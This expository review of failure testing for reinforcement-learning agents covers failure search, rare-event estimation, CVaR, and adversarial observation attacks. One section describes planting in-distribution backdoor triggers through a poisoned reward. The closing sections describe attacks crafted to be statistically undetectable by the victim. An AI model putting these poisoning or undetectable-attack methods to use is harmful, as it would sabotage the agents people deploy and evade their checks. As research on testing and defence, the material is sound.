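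Given a configuration, the world model predicts the agent's action, the state that follows, the next action and so on. At each step it also predicts the probability that the episode ends there and whether such an ending would be a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σₜ P(the episode ends at step t) · ŷₜ,

where ŷₜ is the failure prediction at step t. DREAMTEST averages this score over several imagined episodes, and a search algorithm uses the average to choose which configurations to run in the real simulator.

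Imagining the episode helps most when failure depends on what happens during it. Xu and colleagues measured how well the scores rank failures above passes, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect ranking and the failure rate for a random one. On DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images, removing the imagined episodes lowered the measure from 0.393 to 0.177. On a humanoid task it hardly changed (0.210 against 0.205), probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid keeps its balance.

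The same experimenters found two faults in how earlier studies counted failures. One is that training logs go out of date, because the agent may have improved since a result was recorded. Xu and colleagues used the finished agent to rerun 4,547 logged configurations of a parking task, 2.6 percent of which had been recorded as failures. Of the recorded failures, 71 (roughly 60 percent) became passes, while 20 passes became failures.

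The other fault is that a search that starts from recorded failures may return those same failures. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure as novel only if its configuration differs from every recorded failure after all numbers are rounded to four decimal places. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by DREAMTEST mutated recorded failures and kept the riskiest results. It produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact replays.

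The table shows the average number of novel failures in 50 simulator runs. The middle column gives the best result for any other predictor combined with a search algorithm.

| Task | DREAMTEST, best search | Best other predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | fewer than 1 |

DREAMTEST's lead over the other predictors is statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. The gap between guided and random testing is much larger than the gaps among the predictors.

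A novel configuration can expose a weakness that is already known. A road that differs from a recorded failure by 0.0001 in one number counts as novel, even if the car leaves the road at the same bend. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the episodes unfolded. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 3.8 novel failures, which covered only 1.1 groups on average. Ranking, which runs the riskiest-looking configurations from a random pool, found 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 groups.

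Ranking also stays closer to the generator's distribution than mutation does. It tests 50 configurations from a pool of 3,000, so any configuration is at most 60 times as likely to be tested as under random testing. Mutation has no such limit, because a mutated road only has to be valid.

In the DonkeyCar experiment, the logged roads and the roads used in random testing probably come from different distributions, which casts doubt on the reference distribution. The finished agent failed on 12.8 percent of the logged roads when the experimenters reran them. At that rate, random testing should have found about six failures in 50 runs, but it found fewer than one, so the logged roads were evidently harder for the agent. One of the paper's "out-of-distribution" sets consists of the 20 percent of poses in a random pool with the largest deviation in torso height, so the label refers to the tail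 of a distribution rather than to poses outside its support.

### Why training leaves rare failures in place

Training can correct a failure only if the agent experiences it. A humanoid agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall two or three times in 300,000, which gives the learning algorithm very little to learn from. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training and found that reliability did not improve steadily and that the last version was not the safest. Using an estimator of failure probability built on the same predictor as the search, they identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select.

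Rare errors can even appear while average performance improves. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this in an artificial classification task. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. One of their networks can draw only an ellipsoid as the boundary between the two classes:

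α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The zᵢ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and training determines the coefficients αᵢ. The network makes no errors on the spheres if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

The experimenters started the network with coefficients that all met this condition and trained it in the usual way. The average loss, which training minimises, kept falling. Yet after 1,000 training steps, an attack could again find points on the spheres that the network misclassified. Training had pushed some coefficients out of the permitted range because this slightly improved the network's confidence on typical points.

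A network with many wrong coefficients can still classify almost every random point correctly. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the errors from coefficients that are too high largely cancel the errors from those that are too low. The network mislabels only points that lie mostly along badly fitted axes, and random sampling almost never produces one. Starting from ordinary random coefficients, the network learned a perfect boundary from 50 million distinct points. With only one million, it got most of the coefficients wrong but still made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

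These results support the explanation that rare failures persist because training includes few examples of rare cases. Training on more data removed this network's errors, but only because an ellipsoid can separate the spheres perfectly.

### Errors that lie close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a more ordinary network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million points. It too made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it using only points on the spheres. Starting from a correctly classified point, the attack takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, rescales the result back onto the sphere, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. Every point it reaches is in the support of the training distribution and has the same density as any other point on that sphere.

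The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A random test can therefore miss errors that are near almost every test point.

A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let d be the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, d is at most about

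Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1 percent, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

This is because nearly all of a sphere's surface in high dimensions lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.045 for n = 500. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they are all in a cap around one pole. But a cap that contains 1 percent of the surface extends down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of only 0.10. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million raises the limit on d only from 0.10 to 0.23.

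The theorem applies to every classifier with a given error rate, regardless of how it was trained, but it does not prove that a classifier must make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between points would classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84 apart, so the distances show which points are on the same sphere.

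*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, concludes that the spheres argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may lie on a structured surface rather than fill a sphere evenly.

The argument is even weaker for the racing car. Twelve numbers describe each track. If tracks were spread evenly over a sphere in 12 dimensions, a classifier could have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and an average distance of about 0.85 from a track to the nearest error, over half the typical distance between two random points. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with their attack when they trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions. Thin coverage is therefore a better explanation than geometry for the racing car's crashes. Geometry could matter more for the warehouse robot, whose layouts have 400 cells, or for an adversary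 who can interfere at every step of a long episode.

### A controlled comparison with image classifiers

It is often hard to say exactly which environments an agent trained on. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem with image classifiers in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about 500,000 training pictures of 3D objects, drawing the camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so they could check whether any new picture was inside the training distribution.

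CMA-Search starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and looks for nearby camera or lighting settings that make it fail. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of settings, keeps the most promising and samples the next batch around them. Changing the camera settings produced an error in 71 percent of cases, with an average change of 1.83 percent in the camera's position. Changing the lighting produced an error in 42 percent of cases, with an average change of 6.52 percent. None of these errors can be due to a difference between the training and test distributions.

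However, the classifiers were only 58 to 82 percent accurate on random pictures of the objects they had trained on, so a random picture often caused an error too. A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes fails far less often. The results show that familiar settings do not guarantee a correct answer, but they provide little evidence about whether rare errors lie close to typical inputs.

Madan and colleagues also ran CMA-Search on simple artificial data, with classes drawn from two separate uniform distributions. The classifiers had over 99 percent accuracy, but until the training set reached a critical size, the search found an in-distribution error near almost every correctly classified point. This size was almost 100 times larger in 100 dimensions than in 20. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points were not enough.

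The errors lay close to the true boundary between the classes, not scattered at random. This fits the idea that a finite sample contains too few points near the boundary to locate it exactly. Adding dimensions worsens this shortage because it greatly increases the number of examples needed.

When the experimenters retrained a 100-dimensional classifier on its original 100,000 points plus 20,000 errors that the search had found, the search still found errors from every starting point. They had expected this because the new examples came from the same distribution as the old ones, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger.

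In 20 dimensions, the experimenters took a classifier that resisted the search and retrained it, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights affected its resistance far more than changing the training data. The search succeeded from 99 percent of starting points with new initial weights, but from only 8 percent with newly drawn training data. Two networks can therefore have the same training distribution and near-perfect accuracy but differ greatly in how easily a search finds their errors. The maze failures, by contrast, transferred even between different architectures.

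### Failures planted during training

Some in-distribution failures are deliberate. An attacker who controls the training process can teach an agent to behave normally until it observes a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then to pursue a different goal. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) distinguishes triggers by whether the environment could produce them. A simple trigger is a pattern that the unaltered environment could never produce, such as a greyed-out corner of an Atari screen. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern that can occur in ordinary observations, even if only very rarely.

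The main example is a grid world in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger is a layout in which the extra line forms a cross or a T with the river. In training, the agent received the usual reward until it saw this pattern. After that, it received a positive reward only for entering one of the lava squares in the pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

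A trigger can also arise from what other agents do. In a pursuit game, several pursuers have to surround a randomly moving evader. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer by rewarding it for being one step away from completing the capture and penalising it for the capture itself. It then often got within one step of the capture without completing it. This trigger arises in normal play, so nobody has to alter the agent's observations to set it off.

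In these failures, the agent met the trigger many times in training and learned the response that earned the reward, so neither sparse training coverage nor geometry explains them. The agent performs well by the attacker's reward function and fails only by the standard of the people who want to use it.

Ashcraft and Karra expect in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect than simple ones, because detection methods typically look for anomalies, but they did not test this. A failure search does not depend on anomalies, so it could in principle find the lava pattern. The tester would need to define failure separately from the logged rewards, for example as any contact with lava. If the tester labeled success and failure using the rewards in the poisoned training log, the predictor would learn that walking into the lava pattern is a success.

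## How should robustness inside the distribution be measured?

A failure search can show that an agent fails inside its training distribution, but not how often. An agent that falls once in 1,000 episodes and one that falls once in 10 million could both fall from the first pose that a good search picks. To compare them, a tester has to estimate each agent's probability of falling, which takes a different method and many more episodes.

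### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks for a tester who can run a system but not analyse its internals. Falsification means searching for any failure. Most-likely failure analysis means searching for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the environment. Failure probability estimation means estimating how likely the system is to fail when the environment is sampled at random from that model.

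Let f(c) be the chance that the agent fails on configuration c. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester who knew f would find a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly on the configuration where f(c) is highest. Those runs would provide no information about any other configuration. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) raises a similar objection to falsification methods in general, which tend to converge on a single failure.

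The most likely failure can also be a poor guide to robustness. On the warehouse robot's floor, each extra obstacle makes a layout nine times less likely. The most likely failing layout is therefore the one that traps the robot with the fewest obstacles, a nearly empty floor that the generator almost never makes.

The failure probability takes every configuration into account:

μ = Σ p(c) f(c),

where p(c) is the probability of c under the reference distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating μ accomplishes the other two tasks as well, because the tester finds failures along the way and can pick out the likeliest. The converse is not true, since a tester who has found one failure may know nothing about the rest.

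### The cost of random testing

If episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n random episodes is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−μn) when μ is small. For this chance to be at most 5 percent, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(20)/μ ≈ 3/μ.

The humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. If n episodes pass without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that μ is below 3/n. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the tester can claim only that the agent fails less than about once in 3,300 episodes.

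Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Before deploying the car, the company has to show that it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. By the formula above, this takes about 300 million test miles without a crash.

Measuring the failure probability μ takes even longer than seeing one failure. The number of failures in n episodes has a mean of nμ and a standard deviation of about √(nμ), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nμ). An error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for the humanoid. To check their methods against a reliable figure, the experimenters ran the humanoid for 20 million random episodes, which reduced two standard errors to no more than 20 percent of the estimate.

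Some standard formulas greatly overstate how many episodes a test needs. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of missing a failure probability of μ₀ or more to 2e^(−2nμ₀²), where n is the number of episodes. For μ₀ = 1/100,000, lowering this limit to 5 percent takes 18 billion episodes, compared with 300,000 by the direct calculation. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any outcome between 0 and 1, however much it varies, so it doesn't take into account the very small variance of rare failures.

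### Importance sampling

A tester can reduce the cost by choosing riskier configurations on purpose and correcting for the choice afterwards. This method is called importance sampling. The tester draws from a proposal distribution q, which makes failures more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(c) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

μ = Σ p(c) f(c) = Σ q(c) · [p(c)/q(c)] · f(c).

The right-hand side is an average over configurations drawn from q. The tester therefore draws c₁, …, cₙ from q, runs the agent once on each, sets Cᵢ to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculates

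μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(cᵢ)/q(cᵢ)] · Cᵢ.

The factor p(c)/q(c) is the importance weight, the inverse of the density ratio. If the proposal makes a layout 50 times as likely as the generator does, a failure on that layout counts as 1/50 of a failure. The expected value of μ̂ is μ for any proposal that can produce every configuration on which failure is possible, i.e. q(c) > 0 wherever p(c)f(c) > 0.

An environment outside the support has p(c) = 0, so its weight in the sum is zero. Suppose the tester adds fifty runs on a 30 × 30 floor, which the warehouse generator never makes, and the robot fails in all of them. The sum stays the same, because each of these runs has zero weight. The failures may matter a great deal to someone who owns a larger warehouse, but they aren't evidence of how often the robot fails on the generator's layouts.

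The choice of proposal affects how much the estimate varies between repetitions. If the agent either always or never fails on each configuration, the best proposal is

q*(c) = p(c) f(c)/μ.

Every draw from q* produces a failure with a weight of exactly μ, so a single episode would be enough to calculate μ. But Corso and colleagues note that constructing q* requires already knowing μ, so testers try to approximate q* instead.

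When chance events during the episode also matter, the best proposal is different. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is then smallest if q(c) is proportional to

p(c) √f(c).

Suppose two layouts are equally common, and the robot always fails on one but fails only 1 percent of the time on the other. The proposal should draw the second layout a tenth as often as the first. Drawing it only a hundredth as often would make failures there extremely rare and give each one a very large weight, so the estimate would be unstable.

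The experimenters approximate f with the network that predicted failures in their search. They draw configurations from the generator, keep each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and run the agent only on those they keep. They weight each failure by the average of this square root over many generator draws, divided by the square root for the configuration where the failure occurred. Errors in the predictor make the method less efficient but do not bias it, as long as no predicted risk is zero.

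In the driving task, this estimator needed 750 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95 percent of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The 510,000 figure agrees well with theory. To be that accurate that often, a random tester has to run enough episodes to expect almost five failures, because with fewer it is too likely to see none or only one. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, five falls would take 550,000 episodes, about twice as many as the agent was trained on.

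Estimating the probability of failure still takes far more episodes than finding one failure. With the same predictor, finding a humanoid fall took a median of 33 episodes, and a rough estimate of the probability took about 450 times as many. The reduction in episodes relative to random testing was also much smaller for estimation, at 34-fold compared with 3,100-fold for search. A search can concentrate on the riskiest poses, but estimation must also sample moderately risky ones, which may account for many of the falls.

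Even rough estimates are useful for choosing between agents. Of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent that the experimenters compared, 36 never failed during random testing, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them.

### A trap that appears once in 100,000 layouts

Suppose the warehouse robot fails only when five particular cells in front of the loading dock all contain obstacles. These obstacles form a U-shaped pocket, and the robot drives in and never backs out, although there is a clear route around it. Each cell has an obstacle with probability 0.1, so the generator produces the pocket with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Discarding the rare layouts without a route barely changes this probability.

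In 1,000 random tests, the chance of meeting the pocket at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

The tester will therefore almost always report no failures, which shows only that the failure probability is below about 0.3 percent. If a test does land in the pocket, the tester will probably see one failure in 1,000 tests and estimate a failure probability 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to the true probability.

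Now suppose the tester suspects the pocket. In one test out of ten, on average, the tester places the five obstacles by hand and lets the generator fill the rest of the floor. The other tests use ordinary layouts. The pocket is now about 10,000 times as likely as under the generator, so a failure there has a weight of about 1/10,000. In 100 tests, the tester can expect about ten failures, which gives

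μ̂ = (1/100) · 10 · (1/10,000) = 1/100,000.

The number of pockets in 100 tests has a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate is typically within about 30 percent of the true value. Random testing would need about 1.1 million episodes for the same accuracy.

### Failures that the proposal misses

The tester in this example already suspected the pocket. Suppose there is a second trap, near the packing station, that the tester doesn't know about. It requires only four particular obstacles, so it is ten times as common as the pocket, and the true failure probability is about 11 in 100,000. The tester runs the same 100 tests. About 90 of them use ordinary layouts, and the chance that any of these contains the second trap is less than 1 percent. The tester will almost certainly see only the first trap and report a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, which is one eleventh of the true value.

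The method is still unbiased. In the few repetitions where the second trap appears, one failure with a weight of 1.11 raises the estimate to about 1.1 percent, a hundred times too high. On average, these overestimates offset the underestimates in the other repetitions, but a tester who runs the evaluation once is unlikely to encounter the second trap.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that such an underestimate can pass the usual checks. In its example, a system receives a number from a standard normal distribution and fails if the number is too high or too low. The tester knows only about the high failures and draws from a normal distribution centred on the upper threshold. If the thresholds are 4 and −3, the true failure probability is about 0.0014, but the estimate settles near 0.00003, about 44 times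 too low, because this distribution produces a number below −3 only about once in a trillion draws. The weighted results vary little from draw to draw, so the estimate appears precise.

This result limits what we can infer from a stable estimate. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator must have sampled all the important failures, because the variance would otherwise have been very large. That inference is sound in their case because they compared the estimates with the results of millions of random episodes. A tester who can't run that many episodes has only the variance within the sample, which stays low until one of the missed failures is sampled.

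Several precautions reduce the risk without removing it. One is to mix the proposal with the reference distribution, which keeps the weights bounded. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating the rate of rare errors in language models. The warehouse tester's proposal is already mixed in this way, since nine tests in ten use ordinary layouts, but it still misses the second trap. Another precaution is to run random testing alongside the guided estimator and use the random-testing result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only when failures are common enough for random testing to find them.

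Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, possibly along with some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of that region. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption is plausible for the strength of a headwind but false for the warehouse robot, because a sixth obstacle across the mouth of the pocket would prevent the failure by keeping the robot out.

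### From the average to the worst case

The failure probability describes an environment that nobody has chosen to cause failures, while a worst-case measure assumes an adversary who can pick any environment in the support. The density-ratio bound connects the two. Suppose an adversary may make any layout at most k times as likely as the generator does, so that q(c) ≤ k p(c). The chance of failure is then

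Σ q(c) f(c) ≤ k Σ p(c) f(c) = kμ.

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the adversary can raise the chance of failure to at most min(1, kμ). If the robot always fails on some layouts and never on the others, the adversary can reach this limit by making every failing layout k times as likely.

The limit is lower if failures depend partly on chance. The table compares the robot that always fails in the five-obstacle pocket with a second robot that can handle every layout but whose motor cuts out at random in one in 1,000 episodes. It shows the highest chance of failure that an adversary can cause by choosing layouts.

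| Largest allowed density ratio k | Robot with the pocket weakness | Robot with the faulty motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 or more | certain | 1 in 1,000 |

The robot with the faulty motor is 100 times less reliable on average, but it is more reliable than the other robot against an adversary with k above 100. Which robot is more robust therefore depends on how selective the adversary is, so a tester has to specify the level of selectivity the robot should withstand.

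This scale corresponds to a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use an equivalent definition:

CVaR_α(Z) = max E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Z is the cost, and ξ is the density ratio by which an adversary reweights each outcome. The cap of 1/α on ξ corresponds to k. At α = 1 the adversary can change nothing, so CVaR is the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the maximum cost.

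If a failure has a loss of 1 and a success a loss of 0, the formula again gives min(1, kμ). When μ is at most 1/k, the worst 1/k of episodes include all the failures, so the share of failures among them is μ/(1/k) = kμ. Here the adversary reweights whole episodes, including the chance events within them, so it could also make the faulty motor cut out more often. The table's adversary controls only the layout, so the corresponding CVaR is that of f(c), the chance of failure on each layout.

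Chow and colleagues extend the result to an adversary who alters the transition probabilities at every step. They require the product of the density ratios along each trajectory to be at most a budget η. The worst expected cost under this budget equals the CVaR at α = 1/η. The adversary can spread the budget over many steps or use it all on one, whereas separate limits on each step have no shared budget.

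The same paper proposes an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the algorithm returns a worse policy. The error is in how the algorithm chooses a policy. The step-by-step calculation of CVaR is still valid for a fixed policy, which is what someone testing a trained agent needs.

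The adversary cannot leave the support at any finite k, because k times zero is zero. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) makes the same point about CVaR, whose adversary only multiplies probabilities and so cannot affect events with zero probability. Even in the limit where α reaches zero, CVaR gives only the worst outcome possible under the reference distribution. A 30 × 30 floor is outside the support, so no finite k or value of α includes it.

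A moderate k also effectively excludes layouts that are possible in theory but practically never occur. All layouts with 200 or more obstacles have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, which an adversary with k = 1,000,000 could raise to at most about 10⁻⁸⁴. The same adversary could raise the probability of the empty floor only from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 5 × 10⁻¹³. A threshold on the probability of each layout, however, would allow the empty floor along with the ordinary layouts.

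### Choosing a measure

A worst-case measure is appropriate when someone is trying to make the robot fail. A saboteur who has discovered the pocket can build it every morning, however rarely the generator produces it. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't depend on the probabilities, because a robot that copes with every layout in a set will cope with any distribution over that set.

But the worst case is not very informative about agents that do have weaknesses. A single layout on which the robot always fails brings its worst-case chance of failure to 1, even if that layout would never appear in practice. Most agents complex enough to be interesting probably have such a layout, so the measure cannot rank them. A search can also prove only that the worst case is at least as bad as the failures it has found. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers the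 space of possibilities, such as the radius of the largest region without a test. These measures don't need a probability model, but they are hard to compute in many dimensions. The warehouse floor has 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible arrangements of obstacles, so no practical number of tests could come close to covering them.

Testers can use a probability estimate to rank agents, and a company can use it to weigh the harm from failures against the benefits of using the robot. The estimate leaves out failures that the proposal misses, and it depends on the choice of reference distribution. The tester knows the generator's probabilities exactly in a simulator, but for a real warehouse somebody has to construct them from data or expert judgement, and they may be wrong.

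Suppose the staff of a real warehouse stack pallets in a way that creates the pocket in one layout out of 100. The robot's true failure probability there is 1 percent, a thousand times the estimate, even though the estimate was correct for the generator. A tester who learns the real frequency can reuse the same 100 tests. If the rest of the floor is as random as before, each of the ten failures now has a weight of 0.01/0.1, or 1/10, and the tests give the correct figure of 1 percent.

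A tester who doesn't know the real frequencies can still use the density-ratio bound. If no layout is more than k times as likely in the real warehouse as under the generator, the true failure probability is at most kμ. Chow and colleagues similarly interpret CVaR as a measure of robustness to errors in the model. With k = 1,000, the bound for the pocket is 1 percent, which is the true figure in this example. But no value of k works if the real warehouse contains something the generator could never make, such as a pallet lying diagonally across two cells. The tester then needs new tests that include such pallets.

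## Do altered observations leave the training distribution?

The failures in the last two sections came from choosing the environment while the agent's sensors worked normally. An adversary can also leave the environment unchanged and falsify what the agent observes. Most such attacks produce observations that could not have occurred in training, even if they look ordinary to a person. But an adversary who controls the observations for a whole episode can make the agent fail without showing it anything unusual.

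### Pixel attacks on game-playing agents

In 2017, two groups independently took the attack that makes a classifier see a gibbon in a picture of a panda and used it on agents that play Atari games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* covers four games and three learning algorithms. The agent's input is the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, or 28,224 numbers in all. The attack adds to this input x the change

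η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the weights of the network, y for the preferences it assigns to the possible actions, and J for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so it brightens or darkens every pixel by exactly ε.

Game frames aren't labeled with a correct action, so the experimenters compute the loss from the action the policy ranks highest, assuming that a well-trained policy usually ranks a good action highest. The attack therefore pushes the agent away from the action it would otherwise take.

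In many cases, a change of ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. An 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding removes a change this small. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. An attacker without access to the victim's network could compute the change on another network trained for the same game. Changes computed this way did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games.

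Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the network's output in the same direction. If the network were a linear function with weights wᵢ, the attack would change its output by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with √n. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared random noise with calculated changes on a Pong agent that sees frames of 42 × 42 pixels, for which √n is 42. Random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, and noise of up to 0.05 severely degraded its play. A calculated change of 0.001 was enough for a successful attack, a gap of about the size that the crude linear model predicts.

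The comparison also shows that unfamiliarity alone does not explain these failures. Normal Pong frames contain no random speckle, so the noisy frames were outside the training distribution too, yet the agent coped with noise twenty times as large as the calculated change that made it fail.

An attacker does not need to alter every frame. Kos and Song tried altering only every tenth frame, which had little effect. They then computed a new pattern every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which worked as well as computing a new pattern for each frame. Finally, they altered a frame only when the agent's value function, its estimate of the return still to come, was above a threshold. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, but was much more effective because it disrupted the agent when the agent was about to score.

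Kos and Song also retrained agents on altered frames. The retrained agents withstood gradient-sign changes, including changes larger than those used in retraining, though slower and more thorough attacks might still have worked. Kos and Song mapped which action an agent preferred for inputs around a single frame and found a patchwork in which small changes to the input often switched the action. Retraining seemed to make the patchwork more fragmented.

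### Distance from one frame

An Atari game draws each frame from its internal state by fixed rules, without any camera noise. The attack brightens some background pixels and darkens their neighbours in a pattern that depends on the network's weights. No game state would produce such a pattern, so the altered frame is outside the support of the training distribution, however small ε is. The warehouse robot's altered laser readings were inside the support, because the laser's Gaussian errors make every reading possible.

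*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* also tests a version that limits the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each one. For ε = 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. At equal values of ε, this version did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Pong never shows two balls, so this frame is also outside the support.

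Suppose the attacker also erases the real ball from all four frames of the input and gives the fake ball a plausible path. The frames then show an ordinary Pong position, though not the true one, that could easily have occurred in training. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, they are nearly as far from the true frames as possible, because some pixels have gone from white to black. The frames with the faint pattern are only 0.001 from the true ones by the same measure, but they could never have occurred in training.

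A limit on ‖x′ − x‖ therefore does not limit how unlikely x′ is under the training distribution. The norm measures distance from one frame, whereas likelihood depends on which frames the game produces and how often. Distance would determine likelihood if the observations had random errors whose density depended only on their size under the same norm. A game's graphics have no such errors, but the laser does. Its eight errors are independent and Gaussian with equal standard deviations, so for a robot in a known position, the density of a set of readings depends only on its Euclidean distance from the true values.

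### The state-adversarial decision process

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues note in *Illusory Attacks* (2022) that much of the work on sensor attacks uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a model that Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each step in this model has four parts.

1. The world is in a state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted substitutes and shows it to the agent.
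3. The agent applies its policy to ŝ and chooses an action a.
4. The world moves to a new state with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends on the true state s.

In most experiments, the state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and B(s) contains every list within a fixed distance of the true one:

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ B}.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker choosing what to show the victim faces its own Markov decision process, one level above the victim's. The attacker's actions are its manipulations, and its reward is often the victim's loss. It can therefore find the best attack with the same planning methods that solve other decision processes. The model covers attacks on states, actions and rewards as well as observations.

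The set B(s) may consist entirely of ordinary states. If an adversary can shift the warehouse robot's perceived position by up to one metre, every false position on open floor is one the robot could have occupied in training. But if the adversary alternates between shifting the position one metre north and one metre south, the robot appears to jump two metres at each step, which is physically impossible even though each observation is familiar. The model allows this because it limits each false observation only by the true state at that moment and does not require successive observations to be consistent with each other.

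Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017) exploit this with a detector that predicts the next frame from previous frames. The detector, one of the earlier ones that Franzmeyer and colleagues list, flags a possible attack if the policy would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the one it receives.

### A limit on detectability

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose limiting the adversary by how easily the victim could notice the attack. Let p be the distribution of everything the victim records in an ordinary episode, meaning its observations and its own actions in order. Let q be the distribution of the same record under attack. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's expected return subject to

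D(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log (p(τ)/q(τ)) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible records τ. Here ε limits a divergence and has nothing to do with the size of a pixel change. The adversary knows the true state and everything the victim has seen and done so far, so it can keep its story consistent. In a perfect illusory attack, the divergence is zero, which means that p and q are identical although the adversary is falsifying observations.

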